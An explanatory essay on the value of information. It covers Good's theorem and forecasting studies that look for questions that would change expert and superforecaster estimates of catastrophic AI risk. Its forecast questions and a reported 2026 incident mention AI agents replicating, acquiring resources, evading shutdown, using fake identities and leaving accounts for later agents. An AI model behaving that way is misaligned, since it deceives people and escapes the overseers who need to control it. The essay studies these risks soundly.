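0.095 × 20 + 0.905 × 5.5 = $6.9 million

so the answer is worth $3.1 million, and a study that cost more than that to produce it would be a waste.

The first question had no value here, but no negative value either. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can never lower expected utility. He was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains with a bet on a horse. The horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows. The puzzle is why the bettor should prefer the probability based on more evidence if each is correct for the evidence behind it.

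Good's answer compares choosing now with choosing after an experiment. Let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act j if hypothesis Hᵢ is true, and let Eₖ be the possible results. The contribution of result k to the expected utility of act j is

g(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × P(Eₖ given Hᵢ) × uᵢⱼ

Someone who chooses now has to pick one act for all the results, and someone who waits can pick a different act for each:

choosing now: the maximum over j of Σₖ g(j, k)

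choosing afterwards: Σₖ of the maximum over j of g(j, k)

The second quantity can't be smaller, because a person who waits is free to pick the same act whatever the result. The two are equal only if one act is best for every possible result. Torsell notes that Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, that Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and that Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954.

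Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out the proof's assumptions. The experiment must not change what it measures. Costello violates this assumption in an Abbott and Costello film when he has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The person must also be certain that they will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Finally, the theorem belongs to Savage's decision theory, in which the probabilities of the possible states of the world don't depend on the act.

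Good's theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which treats a person's own choice as evidence about the world. Skyrms shows this with Newcomb's problem. A player can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a second box that visibly contains $1,000. A good predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if she expected the player to take it alone. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. But if the predictor offers a free look inside first, the theorist will refuse. After looking, the theorist would take both boxes whatever was there, and being someone who does that is evidence that the opaque box is empty. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false".

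The theorem's assumption that people will update as Bayes' rule requires is the doubtful one for ordinary forecasting. Even if they do, the theorem guarantees an improvement only on average, as judged by the person's own prior. A true answer can still mislead, as when an unsafe system passes a good test.

### Looking for questions that both sides would accept

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, tried to find informative questions about catastrophic risk from AI. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about the risk and 11 sceptics (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The concerned group were specialists in AI and its risks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute asked both groups for the probability that by 2100 AI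 would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

For eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls in pairs. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

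Participants and researchers proposed about 250 questions, most of which would be settled by 2030. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers used those two numbers and the original forecast of catastrophe to calculate its probability if the answer was no. The table shows the medians for five questions.

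| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
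| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| US growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Each entry is a separate median, and the medians in one row may come from different people. That is why the concerned group's forecasts for the first question, 25% and 22.8%, don't average to their original 25%, even though one person's forecasts would have to average to that person's original forecast.

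Rosenberg and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the expected information in an answer, whether or not it would affect a decision, and report it as a percentage of the maximum. For each group, the highest-scoring question to be settled by 2030 was whether people the group already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's question was about alignment researchers and scored 2.4% for that group and zero for the sceptics. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters and scored 1.2% for them and 0.4% for the concerned group.

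This makes sense if a trusted colleague's change of mind is a sign of evidence that the forecaster can't yet describe. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem still holds when a person expects a change in belief without knowing what will cause it, as long as they trust the change. But a question about whether a colleague will change their mind is useless for persuading people who don't trust that colleague, and it doesn't identify what to observe.

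Individuals did better with a question of their own. The best question that would be settled by 2030 scored 5.3% for the typical concerned participant and 9.5% for the typical sceptic. For someone who starts at 25%, a question scores about 5% if it has a one-in-five chance of lowering the forecast to 6% and otherwise raises it to 30%. Several popular topics scored zero for the median person in both groups, including economic growth to 2030 and whether the US government would require testing before deployment.

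Participants also disagreed about whether a given answer should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. The most informative question for the concerned group, at 8.9%, was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten participants thought such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

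### Who expects the gap to close

The question about replication and shutdown did the most to narrow the gap between the two groups. It was the best question for this in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The question named ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and allowed for similar evaluators.

Rosenberg and colleagues work through the figures for the pair with the median result, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20% and the chance of a yes at 15%. Yael's estimates were 22.9% and 31.5%. A yes would move Blake to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap between them. A no would leave Blake at about 0.20% and bring Yael down to 19.4%.

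To find the expected gap, the researchers gave a yes a probability of 22%, a compromise between the two forecasts. The expected gap is then 21.7 percentage points, about one point less than the original 22.7. (They report a reduction of 5.35%, using a logarithmic measure of disagreement.)

Yael can't expect to move closer to Blake, because by her own probabilities her expected posterior equals her prior of 22.9%. Blake thinks a yes is less likely, and by his probabilities Yael's expected posterior is 21.1%. The predicted convergence therefore comes from a probability that neither of them holds. A third party could reasonably make that forecast, but neither participant is agreeing in advance to be persuaded.

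An undecided observer could learn more from this question than either Blake or Yael, because the answer is evidence about whose forecasts to trust as well as about the risk. Suppose the observer gives their views equal weight, which makes the risk of catastrophe 11.6%. A yes is 2.1 times as probable on Yael's view as on Blake's, so it would raise the weight on her view to 68% and the observer's forecast to 20.7%. A no would lower them to 45% and 8.8%. The expected information is about 3.1% of the maximum for the observer, compared with 1.4% for Yael and almost nothing for Blake.

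### Questions written for their information

Public forecasting platforms have many questions about AI, but people mostly write them because the events matter in themselves. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether questions written for their information value would do better. They interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters, asking each for plausible events that would significantly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the outcome.

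Eight forecasters, seven of them officially designated superforecasters, then gave conditional forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with ten popular AI questions from two platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

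| Question | Average share of maximum information |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes or movement | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Best platform question: success of a project to align very capable AI | 0.28% |
| Second-best: a long-running bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |

The result is good evidence that careful interviews can produce questions that forecasters consider more informative. It is weaker evidence about how much forecasters will learn from the answers, because the scores come from what eight people said they would do. The comparison was also with popular questions, so another method designed to produce informative questions might have done as well with less effort. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that their method took a lot of labour, and suggest shorter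 interviews or help from language models.

Asking for informative events also changed the topics. Questions about concrete harms from AI rose from 7% of the platform questions to 20% of the new set, while those about how fast AI would advance fell from 48% to 36%.

### What has happened since

Both studies collected their forecasts in 2023 or earlier, and AI has changed a great deal since then, but most of the questions in *Roots of Disagreement* run until 2030. A question can resolve yes at any time but can't resolve no before its deadline, and much of the convergence expected from the question about METR depends on a no.

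In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed incidents in which agents used fake identities and left accounts behind for later agents. These incidents are relevant to that question but don't settle it, because a yes answer requires an evaluator to conclude that models can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a test.

In an earlier tournament in 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and specialists expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, about ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the specialists did.

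That is a reason to trust both groups less about the pace of AI. But forecasters can be badly wrong about AI's abilities and, by their own conditional forecasts, have little reason to change their minds about the danger. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked in the 2023 study about AI solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% if the answer was yes and 0.10% if it was no. The concerned group's medians were 20% and 23.8%, so a yes would, if anything, have made them less worried.

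The eight-week study gives a little evidence of whether people change their forecasts as they say they will. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI after the release of GPT-4. The group's median forecasts were 18% if new AI regulation passed by 2030 and 27.8% if it didn't, so these three changed their forecasts in the direction the group had indicated. But one of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a change in public attitudes that had not yet produced any regulation.

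Changes like this will make the stated updates hard to check. The median concerned forecast was expected to fall from 25% to 22.8% if evaluators found no dangerous autonomy by 2030, less than half as far as it fell during the study. A proper check requires asking the same people again and separating the effect of each answer from that of everything else they have learned. Surveys of other panels, or surveys about when AI will reach some level of ability, can't show whether these participants updated as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues propose to follow up as their questions start to be settled in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series on the forecasting platform, includes the four most informative of their nearer-term questions and pairs each with the question about extinction, so anyone can record a conditional forecast before the answer is known.

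### Errors in conditional forecasts

The method depends on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened. *Roots of Disagreement* contains evidence that they know this only imprecisely. The question about replication and shutdown appeared twice with slightly different wording, once for a ten-minute forecast and once for an hour-long one. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk, given a yes, was 0.25% in the quick version and 1.0% in the longer one. The concerned group put the chance of a yes at 40% in the quick version and 25% in the longer one.

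On a question about AI killing increasing numbers of people in two separate events, the concerned group's median was 37% after a yes and 23% after a no in the quick version. In the more carefully worded version, it was 17% after a yes and 23% after a no, so the group now saw less risk after a yes than after a no. The new wording may explain part of the change. Still, a ranking based on ten-minute forecasts from 22 people can't be very reliable, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that chance could account for many of the differences in rank.

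Small errors in estimated probabilities matter most for the questions that look most valuable. In the example with the 10% prior, suppose the chance of a yes when the hypothesis is false is 10% instead of 5%. A yes then raises the forecast to 36% instead of 53%, and the expected information falls by a third. If researchers pick the top few questions out of dozens, they will tend to pick ones whose value the forecasters overestimated.

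Participants could also interpret a conditional forecast in two ways. If a government passes strict AI rules, the rules may reduce the risk, but their passage may also be a sign that something frightening has happened. Most participants seem to have included both effects. That is right for updating a belief, but it means their forecasts can't show whether the rules would help. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another way to compare views, in which one forecaster uses the structure of another's model with their own probabilities. This would at least show where two people disagree about how one event leads to another.

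### Why good questions may be rare or late

Someone whose forecast is already close to zero can't expect to change it much. A sceptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that their forecast will ever rise above 1%, because a higher chance would make the expected posterior larger than the prior. The sceptics considered the events that would alarm them most very unlikely. Two escalating incidents of AI killing people would have raised their median to 1.3%, but they gave this a probability of about 0.2%, so the question's score was close to zero.

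The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* adds that there is probably no single question whose answer would bring together people who disagree strongly, since they would already disagree less if there were one. Several answers together might do more, but the researchers didn't ask how the questions were related. If METR finds that AI can evade shutdown, AI is probably also closer to writing and deploying new AI by itself, so the answer to that second question would add less than its own score suggests.

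The two groups also expected the danger at different times. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40% to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450. A sceptic who thinks the danger is centuries away has little reason to be reassured by a quiet decade, and an event in 2030 may be weak evidence about the twenty-second century.

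An informative question can still resolve too late to help with a decision. The highest-scoring question in *Conditional Trees*, about large-scale deaths, runs until 2050. In Good's theorem, information has value only because it arrives before the choice, so for a regulator who has to decide this year, a less informative question that resolves by December is worth more.
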